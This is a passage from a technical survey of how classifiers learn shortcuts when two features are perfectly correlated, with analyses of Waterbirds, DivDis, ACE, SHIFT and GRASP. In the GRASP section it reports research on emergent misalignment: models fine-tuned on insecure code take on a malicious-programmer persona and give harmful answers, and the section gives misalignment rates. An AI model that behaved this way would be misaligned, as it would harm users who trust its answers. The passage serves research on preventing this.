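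Theory also suggests a threshold for learning. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that accuracy on conflict cases falls towards zero if the counterexample share shrinks faster than $1/\log d$, where $d$ is the length of the input. They also have preliminary evidence that if the share stays constant, the network eventually learns the intended feature, although it also keeps the shortcut. The threshold applies to very long inputs and does not translate into a percentage for a given dataset.

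*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports sudden transitions as the amount of training data grows. In its experiment with coloured digits, with 500 examples, plain training was 13 percentage points less accurate than training on greyscale images. With 2,000 examples, the gap was 3 points. The paper presents this as consistent with a sudden transition, but two sample sizes are too few to tell a sudden transition from a gradual improvement.

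When the training data contains no counterexamples, the methods have nothing to find. Recall is undefined, every flagged example is a false alarm, and Zhao and colleagues state that gradient alignment no longer applies. *BiasEdit* (2026) tested earlier methods on such training sets and found that their accuracy on conflict cases was often below that of random guessing.

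## Why a perfectly correlated shortcut cannot be detected from the training set

Without counterexamples, the labels contain no information about which feature the designers meant, so no detector that relies on the training set alone can identify it. A developer who thinks of the background can check that it matches the label in all 4,555 Waterbirds pictures left after removing the counterexamples, but this doesn't show whether the background is the shortcut or the thing to recognise.

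### Equal loss, equal likelihood

The argument compares two rules, one that answers by the bird and one that answers by the background.

1. The two rules give the same answer on every training picture.
2. A loss function compares answers with labels, so both rules have the same loss on every picture.
3. In new pictures from the same source, bird and background still agree, so held-out data produce another tie.
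4. Rules that give the same answers make the observed labels equally probable.
5. Evidence that is equally probable under two hypotheses doesn't change their relative odds.

The third step requires the correlation to be complete in the source as well as in the sample. If it is only nearly complete, the two rules are only approximately tied. Two rules that are each wrong on at most a fraction ε of the source disagree on at most 2ε of it. Lee and colleagues conclude that neither training data nor held-out data from the source can separate such rules.

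The last step is Bayes' theorem. If $D$ is the training data and "bird" and "background" stand for the hypotheses that the labels follow one or the other, then

$$\frac{P(\text{bird}\mid D)}{P(\text{background}\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid\text{bird})}{P(D\mid\text{background})}\times\frac{P(\text{bird})}{P(\text{background})}$$

Suppose that 1% of labels are wrong at random under either hypothesis. Each counterexample is then 99 times as probable if the labels follow the bird, and the 240 in ordinary Waterbirds together multiply the odds by about $10^{479}$. Each of the other 4,555 pictures multiplies the odds by 1, and so would a million more like them. (The fixed error rate matters here. The colour and shape stories of Lin and colleagues remain tied despite their many counterexamples because each feature has its own error rate.)

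The fourth step takes the pictures as given. A person could reasonably infer from thousands of photographs with a bird in the middle that the bird is the subject, but that inference depends on knowing how people take photographs, and this knowledge is part of the prior.

### Exchanging the two features

The same conclusion follows from a symmetry. We can represent each picture by two numbers, one for the bird and one for the background, with 1 for water and 0 for land. Without counterexamples, every row of the training set is either (1, 1) with the label "waterbird" or (0, 0) with the label "landbird", so swapping the two columns leaves the training set unchanged.

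A detector that reads this file and names the shortcut must give the same answer before and after the exchange, but the correct answer changes, so the detector is right in only one of the two cases. Guessing at random doesn't help, because a detector that names the first column with probability $p$ is right with probability $p$ in one case and $1-p$ in the other, an average of one half.

In real pictures the two features are less symmetrical, since a background covers more pixels than a bird and a network may learn it sooner. A detector can use such differences to tell the features apart, but not to tell which one the designers meant the network to learn. Nam and colleagues trained networks on Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% counterexamples. On test data where image effect and object were unrelated, accuracy was 98.3% when the label was the effect, such as fog, and 22.7% when it was the object.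 The two tasks differ only in how they label the 1% of pictures where effect and object conflict. Without those pictures, both tasks would have the same training set, and a network that learned the image effect would pass one test and fail the other.

### Goodman's "grue"

Nelson Goodman described a similar puzzle in philosophy. He invented the word "grue", which applies to things examined before some future time $t$ if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every green emerald examined before $t$ therefore fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two hypotheses make conflicting predictions about emeralds examined later. In the shortcut problem, $t$ corresponds to the end of training, and the later emeralds correspond to the conflict cases.

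Goodman argued that "grue" is not artificial just because its definition mentions a time. He introduced a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before $t$ and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention a time to define "green", since it means grue before $t$ and bleen afterwards.

Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, argues that this symmetry is also the weak point of the puzzle. Philosophers already knew that a pattern can continue in many ways. Goodman added the claim that no account of induction could justify choosing one continuation over another, which requires a perfect symmetry. In ordinary cases, outside facts break the symmetry. Gems of one type generally share their physical properties, including colour, and no such regularity holds for grue. If someone extended the symmetry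 to the whole of science, leaving no outside facts, Norton thinks the two descriptions would most likely be different ways of stating the same facts, so there would be no need to choose between them.

The type of bird and the background are different facts, since a mallard can be in a forest, and we can tell them apart using outside facts such as the meaning of "waterbird". According to Norton, the methods of induction that fail are those that can't use outside facts. A learner that has only the training labels can't use them either.

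One standard remedy for grue, preferring natural properties, doesn't work for shortcuts. The philosopher W. V. Quine proposed restricting induction to natural kinds, and a Bayesian can give "all emeralds are grue" a very low prior probability. Both approaches work because grue is such a strange property. But bird and background are both ordinary properties, as are the smile and the written word in HappyFaces, so the preference doesn't favor either one. However, the developer can create a counterexample now by pasting a mallard onto a forest, while Goodman's emerald inspector has to wait until $t$.

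### What the methods do without counterexamples

JTT, LfF and group DRO all change how much each training picture counts. If $f_{\text{bird}}$ and $f_{\text{back}}$ are the two rules, then for any weights $w_i$,

$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell(f_{\text{bird}}(x_i),y_i)=\sum_i w_i\,\ell(f_{\text{back}}(x_i),y_i)$$

because the two sums match term by term. Reweighting can favour the bird in ordinary Waterbirds only because the terms differ for 240 pictures.

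In JTT, a first model that has learned the background well makes no mistakes on the training set, so the error set is empty and the second stage is plain ERM. If the developer stops the first model earlier, the error set contains pictures it has not yet learned, perhaps dim photographs or unusual lakes, and the second stage multiplies the weight of these merely difficult pictures by $\lambda$.

LfF cannot end up with an empty error set because it weights every picture, but its weights also measure only difficulty. A picture that is equally easy for both of its networks gets a weight of 0.5. If the biased network gives the correct label of a foggy lake scene a probability of 30% and the second network gives it 60%, the weight rises to 0.70, even though the bird matches the background.

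Group DRO is given labels that identify the background as the shortcut, but it can't use them because two of its four groups are empty. Empty groups have no average loss, and the extra term $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ for small groups is undefined for them. The other two groups are the two classes. Group DRO can prevent the network from performing poorly on waterbirds, but classifying by bird and classifying by background both already give zero training error in each class.

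EIIL divides the data into environments instead of choosing weights directly. When the reference model uses only the shortcut, the ideal second environment contains the examples whose label and shortcut differ. At α = 0 there are no such examples, so this environment is empty.

The algorithm then has no basis for choosing one division over another. With only the 950 aligned pictures from the earlier example, every slope has the same sign, and the sizes of the two environments' slopes add up to 0.147 however the algorithm divides the pictures.

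Creager and colleagues also describe a simpler search, which sorts examples into bins by the reference model's output and then splits each bin by label. If the reference model makes no mistakes, this search puts all waterbirds in one environment and all landbirds in the other. The invariance condition compares examples from the two environments that have the same extracted value, and here there are none. However the examples are divided, bird and background each predict the label perfectly in both environments, so the invariance condition can't distinguish between the two features.

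Lee and colleagues removed the counterexamples from benchmarks and then ran ERM, JTT and group DRO on them. In the first CelebA task in the table, the label is whether the person's mouth is slightly open and the shortcut is lipstick. In the second, the label is whether annotators found the person attractive and the shortcut is a smile.

| Test | Guessing | ERM | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
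| Waterbirds, worst group | 50.0% | 7.0% | 26.5% | 47.1% |
| Waterbirds, average | 50.0% | 60.5% | 44.6% | 55.6% |
| CelebA, open mouth, worst group | 50.0% | 57.0% | 51.2% | 59.3% |
| CelebA, attractive, worst group | 50.0% | 41.1% | 59.8% | 61.3% |
| Sentence pairs, worst group | 33.3% | 22.8% | 40.5% | 39.8% |

On Waterbirds, JTT and group DRO have higher worst-group accuracy than ERM, but that accuracy is still below guessing, and both methods lower average accuracy. Some of the other gains are substantial. This is consistent with the argument, because reweighting can change which of the many perfectly fitting rules a network learns, and the new rule may happen to be better. But the training labels can't show whether it is, and for the open mouth JTT made things worse.

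### Simplicity and margin as tie-breakers

Training always ends with some particular classifier, so something must select between the two rules that fit the training data equally well, and simplicity is one candidate. In the description-length account of Marty and colleagues, neither rule needs extra bits at α = 0, so the shorter rule still has the shorter total description however much data the developer collects. In Bayesian terms, a preference for short rules is a prior that the data never correct.

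This prior helps when the designers want the simpler feature and does harm when they want the more complex one. Lee and colleagues tested the harmful case with inputs that combine a handwritten digit and a small photograph. In training, every 0 appeared with a car and every 1 with a truck, and the intended feature was the vehicle. On test inputs with all four combinations, ERM, JTT and group DRO did no better than guessing.

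Another candidate is the margin, the distance between a classifier's boundary and the nearest training examples. Suppose the bird and the background each contribute +1 or −1 to the input. The linear classifier with the largest margin weights them equally, so a mallard in a forest lies exactly on the boundary. If the background contributes +2 or −2 instead, it gets twice the weight of the bird, and the classifier labels the mallard a "landbird". If the bird has the larger numbers, the classifier labels the mallard a "waterbird". The result depends on the scale of the numbers, which has nothing to do with what the designers meant. Daniels and colleagues make the related point that a boundary with the largest margin tends to cut through the groups on which the two concepts disagree.

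*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) analyses a similar tie-breaker in a simple network with a random first layer. Training selects the second layer with the smallest weights from all those that fit the training data perfectly. Two networks with different random first layers have the same error on new data from the training distribution, but a small shift in the inputs that targets one network can triple its error while barely affecting the other's.

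### Heat maps and causal structure

A developer could also look inside the model with heat maps, which show the parts of a picture that influenced an output. Heat maps work on training pictures, even when there are no conflict cases. If the map for a waterbird classifier highlights the lake, a developer who wants the model to recognize birds knows that something is wrong.

Lee and colleagues show this on the digits and vehicles. They trained a network with two outputs, using unlabelled conflict cases to make the outputs differ. On a training example, both outputs gave the same label, but the map for one highlighted the digit and the map for the other highlighted the vehicle. The researchers could choose the right output from a single example because they already knew they wanted the one that used the vehicle. A map shows which feature a model used, but a person has to specify which feature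 was intended. Maps are also less useful when both features occupy the same pixels, as the shape and colour of a digit do.

Causal analysis of the training data cannot show that the label depends on the bird rather than the background, even though the bird seems to be the reason for the label and the background a coincidence. Many causal methods test whether two variables are still related when a third is held fixed. Among the pictures with a water background, every bird is a waterbird and every label is "waterbird", so neither varies and the test cannot relate them. The same problem arises when the bird is held fixed to test the background. A label that depends only on the bird therefore fits the data as well as one that depends only on the background.

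Data from several environments would help only if the correlation failed in at least one of them. Changing the background behind a bird would create a conflict case, but someone would still have to decide its label.

### Underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that perform equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They distinguish this from structural failure, in which the best predictor for that distribution has to use the spurious feature. For example, one skin-cancer model relied on ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have used information that isn't in the image, so the ink improves predictions on such data. Two-colour Coloured MNIST also causes structural failure, because colour predicts the training labels better than shape does.

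Waterbirds without counterexamples is underspecified. A rule based on the bird classifies the training data perfectly, but so does a rule based on the background, because the data contains no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. D'Amour and colleagues connect this with what causal researchers call a lack of positivity, meaning that some combinations of values have zero probability.

The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is an epidemic. In a standard model, infections at first grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. A growth rate of 0.3 per day fits $\beta = 1.3$ with $D = 1$, but it also fits $\beta = 0.35$ with $D = 20$. At the peak, 2.9% of the population is infected in the first case and 58% in the second. When they fitted such a model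 by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of $D$. They note that real forecasters use outside evidence, such as how the disease progresses in patients and how people come into contact.

They look for underspecification in larger models by repeating the training with a trivial change, such as a new random seed, and comparing the resulting networks on tests designed to reveal different behaviour. If the networks differ on these tests but not on ordinary held-out data, this indicates that the training procedure is underspecified. They call this indicator conservative because retraining explores only some of the possible predictors.

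Agreement between independent training runs is poor evidence that the data determine the rule, because the runs can share a weakness. Lee and colleagues independently trained two networks on Waterbirds without counterexamples and got a worst-group accuracy of 34.8%. Using labelled conflict cases to pick the better network raised it only to 36.0%, so both networks probably had much the same weakness.

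### Features that almost coincide

Even when two features are perfectly correlated, a network rarely recognises both correctly in every picture. A lake in fog can look like a field, and a distant duck can look like a pigeon. Suppose a network misclassifies 1% of backgrounds and 3% of birds. On the 4,555 pictures, the background rule then makes about 46 mistakes and the bird rule about 137, so the background rule seems to fit the labels better. If the error rates were reversed, the bird rule would seem to fit better. The difference shows which feature the network recognises more easily, but doesn't indicate which one the designers meant it to use.

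Such pictures could also affect JTT. Its second model would shift towards the bird if the error set were full of clear ducks on foggy lakes, and towards the background if the set were full of distant ducks on clear lakes.

Small differences are more useful when they depend on the quantity of interest. In the epidemic model, the growth rate falls slightly as people catch the disease. Once 0.1% of the population has been infected, the growth rate is 0.2987 with the first pair of values and 0.2997 with the second. With exact counts, we could tell which pair is right, but real case counts are far too noisy.

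Genetic data have the same difficulty, because many variants almost always occur together. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure, each using a different choice of variants to represent the clusters of variants that occur together. The predictors performed about equally well on British participants, including held-out ones, but their accuracy varied much more on non-British participants. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.135, so the small differences on held-out British data were of little use for identifying which predictors would transfer.

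Labelling mistakes might be a better clue. If 20 of the 4,555 Waterbirds labels were wrong, and all 20 pictures showed a half-hidden bird against a clear background, the labellers were probably looking at the birds. Strictly, the correlation would no longer be complete, because those 20 labels would match neither the bird nor the background. The inference also needs an assumption about how people make mistakes, which the training set doesn't supply.

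## Information from outside the training labels that separates the two features

One new label, such as "waterbird" for a picture of a mallard in a forest, can be enough to choose between the bird rule and the background rule. But it helps only if the developer already has a network that classifies by the bird, and two networks trained in the ordinary way on data without counterexamples may not include one.

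Remedies for complete correlation therefore add information beyond the training labels. Some use unlabelled inputs, some use a person's judgement of what the network has learned, and some use prior knowledge from a pretrained model. Developers who produce their own data can also create the missing counterexamples, such as by generating new training levels for a reinforcement-learning agent.

### Disagreeing heads and a few labels

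DivDis, the method that Lee and colleagues propose in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, needs a second set of pictures, without labels, in which bird and background sometimes conflict. It trains one network with two or more output layers, called heads. Every head learns the training labels, and an extra part of the loss pushes the heads apart on the unlabelled pictures:

$$\sum_i L_{\text{train}}(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j} I(\hat y_i;\hat y_j)+\lambda_2\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big)$$

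The mutual information $I$ measures how much one head's answers reveal about another's, and is zero when the answers are independent. The last term keeps the mix of each head's answers close to a preset mix $p(y)$, so that no head gives every unlabelled picture the same answer.

Suppose there are 100 unlabelled pictures, 25 for each combination of bird and background. Two heads that both use the background always agree, and their mutual information is 0.69. If one head uses the bird instead, the two agree on 50 pictures and their mutual information is zero. Both pairs fit the training labels perfectly, so the mutual information term gives the second pair a lower loss. Rewarding disagreement instead would be riskier, because a head that always gives the opposite of another head's answer still relies on the same feature.

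The developer still has to pick a head. With DivDis, the developer finds the unlabelled images on which the heads disagree most, has a person label them, and keeps the head with the most correct answers. When two heads disagree on a binary label, exactly one is right, so every label is evidence for one of them. One label was enough to choose a head on the images that combine a digit with a vehicle.

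Randomly chosen pictures are less efficient because the heads agree on many of them. Lee and colleagues prove that, for $N$ heads, the following number of random labels is enough to find the best head with probability $1-\delta$:

$$m=\frac{2\,(\ln 2N-\ln\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the next best. For two heads whose error rates differ by 40 percentage points, 55 labels give a 95% chance of success.

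On Waterbirds without counterexamples, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, against 34.8% for a plain ensemble of two networks. With 4 labels, DivDis did better on Waterbirds and CelebA than two other methods did with 128. One added the labelled images to the training set, and the other used them to retrain the last layer. Neither had the unlabelled images that DivDis had, which probably account for much of the difference.

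The next table compares DivDis with the better of ERM and group DRO on training sets without counterexamples. All figures are worst-group accuracies.

| Label | Shortcut | Better of ERM and group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| Open mouth (CelebA) | Lipstick | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| Attractive (CelebA) | Smile | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| Wavy hair (CelebA) | High cheekbones | 83.7% | 67.1% |
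| Heavy make-up (CelebA) | Big lips | 23.0% | 73.5% |
| Sentence pairs | Negation words | 39.8% | 71.5% |

For wavy hair, even plain ERM did better than DivDis, scoring 71.9%. Ordinary training may already favour the hair over the cheekbones, in which case forcing the heads to disagree would hurt more than it helps.

Lee and colleagues also varied the correlation in the labelled digit-and-vehicle images, using a mix ratio from 0 (complete correlation) to 1 (the same mix as the uncorrelated target data). At 0, JTT and group DRO did no better than guessing (50%), while DivDis scored over 75%. At higher ratios the methods performed similarly, since the labelled data then included examples that separate the two features.

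DivDis can also help when counterexamples exist but nobody has labelled the groups. On ordinary Waterbirds, with settings chosen by average accuracy, its worst-group accuracy was 81.0%, compared with 62.5% for JTT. On ordinary CelebA it reached 55.0%, far below the 81.1% that JTT reached when tuned with group labels.

Picking a head works only if one of the heads has learned the intended feature. Lee and colleagues tested this with images made of four tiles, each of which predicted the label perfectly. With four heads, the best head's accuracy on each tile was 99.4% for handwritten digits, 75.1% for house numbers, 66.1% for clothing and 53.4% for small photographs. A network trained directly on the photographs reached 68.7%, so they contained a usable feature that none of the heads had learned well. If that had been the intended feature, labels for choosing a head would have helped little.

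### The assumed rate of disagreement

DivDis rewards heads for making independent predictions on the unlabelled pictures, which assumes that bird and background are independent there. Suppose only 10 of 100 pictures are conflict cases, five of each kind, and the two answers are equally common. A perfect bird head and a perfect background head then agree on 90 pictures, and their mutual information is 0.37 nats. DivDis can reduce it to zero by making the heads disagree on 40 more pictures, even though bird and background agree on all of those.

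Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, studied how the rate of conflict between the two features in the unlabelled data affects DivDis and D-BAT, a similar method that rewards disagreement on every unlabelled input. For a simple two-feature problem, they proved that D-BAT finds the intended feature when the features always conflict, whereas a version of DivDis finds it when they conflict half the time. On images of digits and vehicles, accuracy dropped by up to 30 percentage points as the conflict rate moved away from each method's best rate. It fell to chance when the unlabelled images contained no conflict cases.

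ACE, from Daniels and colleagues, requires only a lower bound on the mix rate, which is the share of unlabelled inputs on which the two features disagree. It works as follows with two heads and answers 0 and 1.

1. Both heads train on the labelled data as usual.
2. ACE finds the $k$ unlabelled inputs for which the answers "0 from head 1 and 1 from head 2" are most probable according to the current heads. It also finds the $k$ inputs for which the reverse is most probable.
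3. It treats those answers as labels and trains the heads towards them.
4. It repeats the selection as the heads change.

If $T_{01}$ and $T_{10}$ are the two selected sets, the loss on the unlabelled data is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x\in T_{01}}\big[\ell(0\mid x,\theta_1)+\ell(1\mid x,\theta_2)\big]+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x\in T_{10}}\big[\ell(1\mid x,\theta_1)+\ell(0\mid x,\theta_2)\big]$$

With 1,000 pictures and an assumed rate of 10%, $k$ is 50. The heads learn to disagree more confidently on about 100 pictures, and the other 900 don't affect this part of the loss. Training starts with an assumed rate of zero and raises it gradually, so the heads begin with the clearest disagreements.

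Daniels and colleagues prove that a perfect bird head and a perfect background head achieve the lowest possible ACE loss if and only if the assumed rate for each kind of conflict is no higher than the true rate. For DivDis, the same holds only when the conflict rate makes the two features independent, and for D-BAT, only when it is 100%. This guarantee is modest because other pairs of heads can have equally low loss. Plain ERM's training loss is also as low as possible for the perfect pair.

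The researchers tested the methods on six tasks with complete correlation and mix rates from 10% to 100%. ACE with an assumed rate of 10% was the most accurate method when the true rate was 10%, but became less accurate as the true rate rose. With an assumed rate of 50%, ACE was the most accurate at true rates of 50% and above but did poorly below that. The researchers used test labels to match each head to a feature, so these scores don't reflect the difficulty of choosing a head.

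A developer could estimate the rate by running ACE with several assumed rates. The loss on held-out data should stay fairly level until the assumed rate exceeds the true one, then rise because the heads have to disagree on inputs where the features agree. Daniels and colleagues found that this pattern was strong on artificial images and weaker on Waterbirds and CelebA. They call their cut-off ad hoc because they chose it knowing the true rates.

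ACE also outperformed ERM on ordinary Waterbirds, where counterexamples exist. With an assumed rate of 50%, its worst-group accuracy was 70.9%, compared with 67.7% for DivDis and 51.1% for ERM. With an assumed rate of 10%, it was only 53.9%. JTT reached 86.7%, though in a different set-up, and the gap suggests that ACE makes less use of the counterexamples. Both ACE heads train on the bird labels, so the 240 counterexamples penalise the head that should learn the background. When the researchers trained that head on background labels instead, worst-group accuracy rose to 75.6%.

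Even with the right rate, the heads may disagree about something irrelevant, as Daniels and colleagues acknowledge. Benoit and colleagues show that the results also depend heavily on the network's architecture and pretraining. On Waterbirds and a set of office and household objects, replacing the best combination of the two with the second best lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. With the training data fixed, they could also choose the unlabelled data so that one architecture learned the intended feature while another scored at chance, or the reverse. Training more than two models did not meaningfully improve results.

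### A person's judgement of internal features

A person can also supply the missing information by inspecting what a network has learned, without labelling any conflict cases. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method of this kind, called SHIFT, and tests it on short professional biographies. In the training set, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so gender was a shortcut for the intended feature, profession.

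Inside a language model, each piece of text becomes a long list of numbers, few of which mean anything on their own. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites such a list $x$ as a sum of a few directions $v_i$ from a large dictionary:

$$x=\sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i+b+\epsilon(x)$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$, $b$ is a constant and $\epsilon(x)$ is what the dictionary does not capture. Many of these features respond to something a person can recognise, such as feminine words.

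The researchers trained a profession classifier on the internal activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. They then estimated how much setting each feature to zero would change the classifier's loss, and kept the 67 features with the largest effects. They read the passages that activated each one most strongly and judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession. Finally, they set those 55 to zero and, in one version, retrained the classifier on the same biased biographies.

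The table gives accuracy on a set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how well the classifier's answers predict gender, so 50% is ideal.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
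| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Retraining helped even though gender still predicted every label perfectly. Because most of the gender information had been removed, the classifier could fit the labels only by using the profession.

According to *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, an Alignment Forum post, this was an easy test. Removing 10 features from the model's first layer, where features represent individual words, gave a profession accuracy of 85.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%. Training a new classifier on biographies without pronouns and gendered titles gave 93.7% and 89.2%. A developer who already suspects that the classifier relies on gender can therefore do without the autoencoder.

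The criticism applies more to the tool than to the information, because choosing which words to delete also requires a person to say that gender is irrelevant. SHIFT would be more valuable if it revealed a shortcut that nobody suspected or that no list of words could capture. The post's author knew of no test on pairs that matter more for safety, such as flattery and correctness.

SHIFT also needs a dictionary that represents the two features separately, and a person who can recognise them. Marks and colleagues report that their autoencoders miss 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations, so a person inspecting the dictionary would not see a shortcut in that remainder.

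Later work has made the feature search faster and more precise. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the biography test on three language models and reports accuracy comparable to SHIFT's with fewer features and much less computing time. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) removed features from the larger model Gemma-2-9B, which reduced its stereotypes about which professions go with which race or gender without making it worse at recognising demographic groups from names. However, the best method for selecting features depended on the stereotype, and a different one worked better for education.

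A language model can help judge which patterns are shortcuts. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) gives a language model training texts without their labels and asks for surface patterns that are common but not logically necessary for the task. The model writes each pattern as a short computer test, such as whether a sentence contains "never". The method then checks whether a classifier relies on the pattern by looking at texts that contain the pattern but don't have the label it usually predicts. Under complete correlation there are no such texts, so this check can't be used. A later step rewrites texts to remove the pattern while preserving their meaning, and measures how the classifier's answers change. That step could still work, because the judgement that the meaning is the same comes from outside the labels.

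### What a pretrained model finds surprising

In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) look for the outside information in the pretrained model. The model was pretrained on far more text than the fine-tuning data contain, and in that text the shortcut and the task usually occurred separately. Fine-tuning the model on data that always combine them should therefore change its parameters by an unusually large amount.

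Their main example is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, also starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. In their account, every example in the insecure-code data contains both the task and the persona of a programmer who hides malicious intent, so the fine-tuning data alone can't separate the two.

The researchers use LoRA, a cheap kind of fine-tuning that adds an update $\Delta W$ to each of many weight matrices. The update is roughly proportional to the sum of the gradients $g_i$ from the $N$ examples. They assume that each gradient has three parts:

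$$g_i=a_i\,u_Sv_S^\top+\mu_T+\xi_i$$

The first part comes from the spurious factor, $\mu_T$ is the task's average contribution, and $\xi_i$ is random variation of typical size $\tau$. Their theorem rests on three assumptions:

1. The spurious factor pushes the weights in the same direction, $u_Sv_S^\top$, in every example. Only its strength $a_i$ varies.
2. The task is complex, so its average push is spread fairly evenly over $r_T$ directions. Different security flaws, for example, may require different changes.
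3. "Spurious means surprising": the average strength $\bar a$ of the spurious push is much larger than the task's average push $\|\mu_T\|$ and the remaining noise $\tau/\sqrt N$.

Let $u_1$ and $v_1$ be the top singular vectors of $\Delta W$, which describe the single direction that accounts for the most change. The theorem states that

$$|u_1^\top u_S|\,|v_1^\top v_S|\ \ge\ 1-\frac{2\|\mu_T\|}{\bar a\sqrt{r_T}}-O\!\left(\frac{\tau}{\bar a\sqrt N}\right)$$

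A left-hand side of 1 means that the direction matches the spurious factor exactly. The proof compares the spurious pushes, which add up to $N\bar a$ in one direction, with the task's pushes, which add up to at most $N\|\mu_T\|/\sqrt{r_T}$ in any single direction. If the spurious push is five times the task's and the task uses 16 directions, the bound is 0.9 before accounting for noise. The bound falls to zero, and so guarantees nothing, if the two pushes are equally large and the task uses four directions.

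Their method, GRASP, fine-tunes the model once to find this direction in each weight matrix, then discards the result and starts again. During the second run it removes the part of every gradient that lies along the direction:

$$g\leftarrow g-\langle g,u_1v_1^\top\rangle\,u_1v_1^\top$$

This prevents the model from strengthening the spurious factor but leaves what it learned in pretraining intact. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), a method from 2025, instead deletes a labelled concept from the model's activations during fine-tuning. That could hurt performance on the task if the concept is also legitimately useful for it.

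The next table compares GRASP with ordinary fine-tuning. The two misalignment figures include incoherent answers. The scores for medical advice and finance run from 0 to 5. The medical score measures how closely the answers follow the instructions used to write the bad advice.

| Fine-tuning data | Side effect, ordinary | Side effect, GRASP | Task score, ordinary | Task score, GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
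| Insecure code | 59.1% misaligned | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | 2.5% misaligned | 0.6% | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| Right-leaning finance posts | 47.3% right-leaning | 39.7% | 0.77 | 0.99 |

The insecure-code result is the strongest, although it rests on 800 answers to only eight questions. When the researchers excluded incoherent answers, ordinary fine-tuning gave 4.0% misaligned answers, the better version of CAFT gave 0.5% with a task score of 84.8%, and GRASP still gave none. On medical advice, a CAFT-style method left more misalignment than GRASP (1.1%) but had a higher task score (2.85).

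The finance data are a weaker test of complete correlation, because 30% of the posts were politically neutral. Before fine-tuning, the model gave right-leaning answers 33.6% of the time and scored 1.69 on financial content. Fine-tuning therefore made its financial answers worse, and GRASP only reduced the damage.

The third assumption is the most doubtful. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues support it with an earlier experiment in which the same insecure code, presented as teaching material, caused no emergent misalignment. They argue that a teacher's persona surprises the model less, so training pushes the model less towards it. But the model might have learned that persona just as strongly without showing misalignment, because a teacher's persona would not produce harmful answers.

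If the task is simple or very new to the model, the largest change may be the task itself, and GRASP would then suppress the behavior the designers wanted. The researchers recommend inspecting the direction and judging whether it is worth removing, which again requires human judgment. A search for surprising links could also miss an unsurprising shortcut. Ducks are usually on or near water in ordinary photographs, so a pretrained image model would probably already encode the link between waterbirds and water.

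## Shortcuts in real systems and whether their training data held counterexamples

In most of the datasets discussed so far, researchers planted the shortcut or removed the examples that contradicted it. When a real system learns a shortcut that nobody planted, someone has to work out afterwards how often it failed in the training data. The best-documented cases come from medical imaging, where researchers can have experts relabel a public archive.

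### Chest drains and heart-monitor wires

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. It is often treated with a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray, so a classifier can find many pneumothoraces by finding the tube. A classifier that relies on this shortcut could miss untreated cases, which can be fatal.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network trained on ChestX-ray14, an archive of 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain. The researchers then labelled the test set for drains and compared the network's AUC on cases with and without them. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random X-ray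 with the disease above a random one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The network's overall AUC was a respectable 0.87, but it was 0.94 on pneumothoraces with a drain and only 0.77 on those without.

Estimates of how often the shortcut failed differ widely. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a drain in 80% of the pneumothoraces in their test set. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) used different annotations of 3,543 random pneumothorax cases from the same archive and found drains in only 50% of the men and 43% of the women. They urge caution because some of these annotations came from non-experts and the two sources disagree. On either estimate, at least a fifth of the pneumothoraces had no drain. The shortcut also fails in the other direction. In CheXpert, another large archive, 23% of the annotated men without a pneumothorax had a drain, as did 15% of the women.

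Counterexamples were common in both classes, yet networks still relied on the drain. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) had already tested for this by sorting X-rays from both archives by disease and drain. Olesen and colleagues found that their network predicted pneumothorax with higher confidence when a drain was present, whether or not the patient had one. The drains also seem to explain most of a known gap in accuracy between men and women. The gap was no longer statistically significant when drains were equally common in both sexes in the test set.

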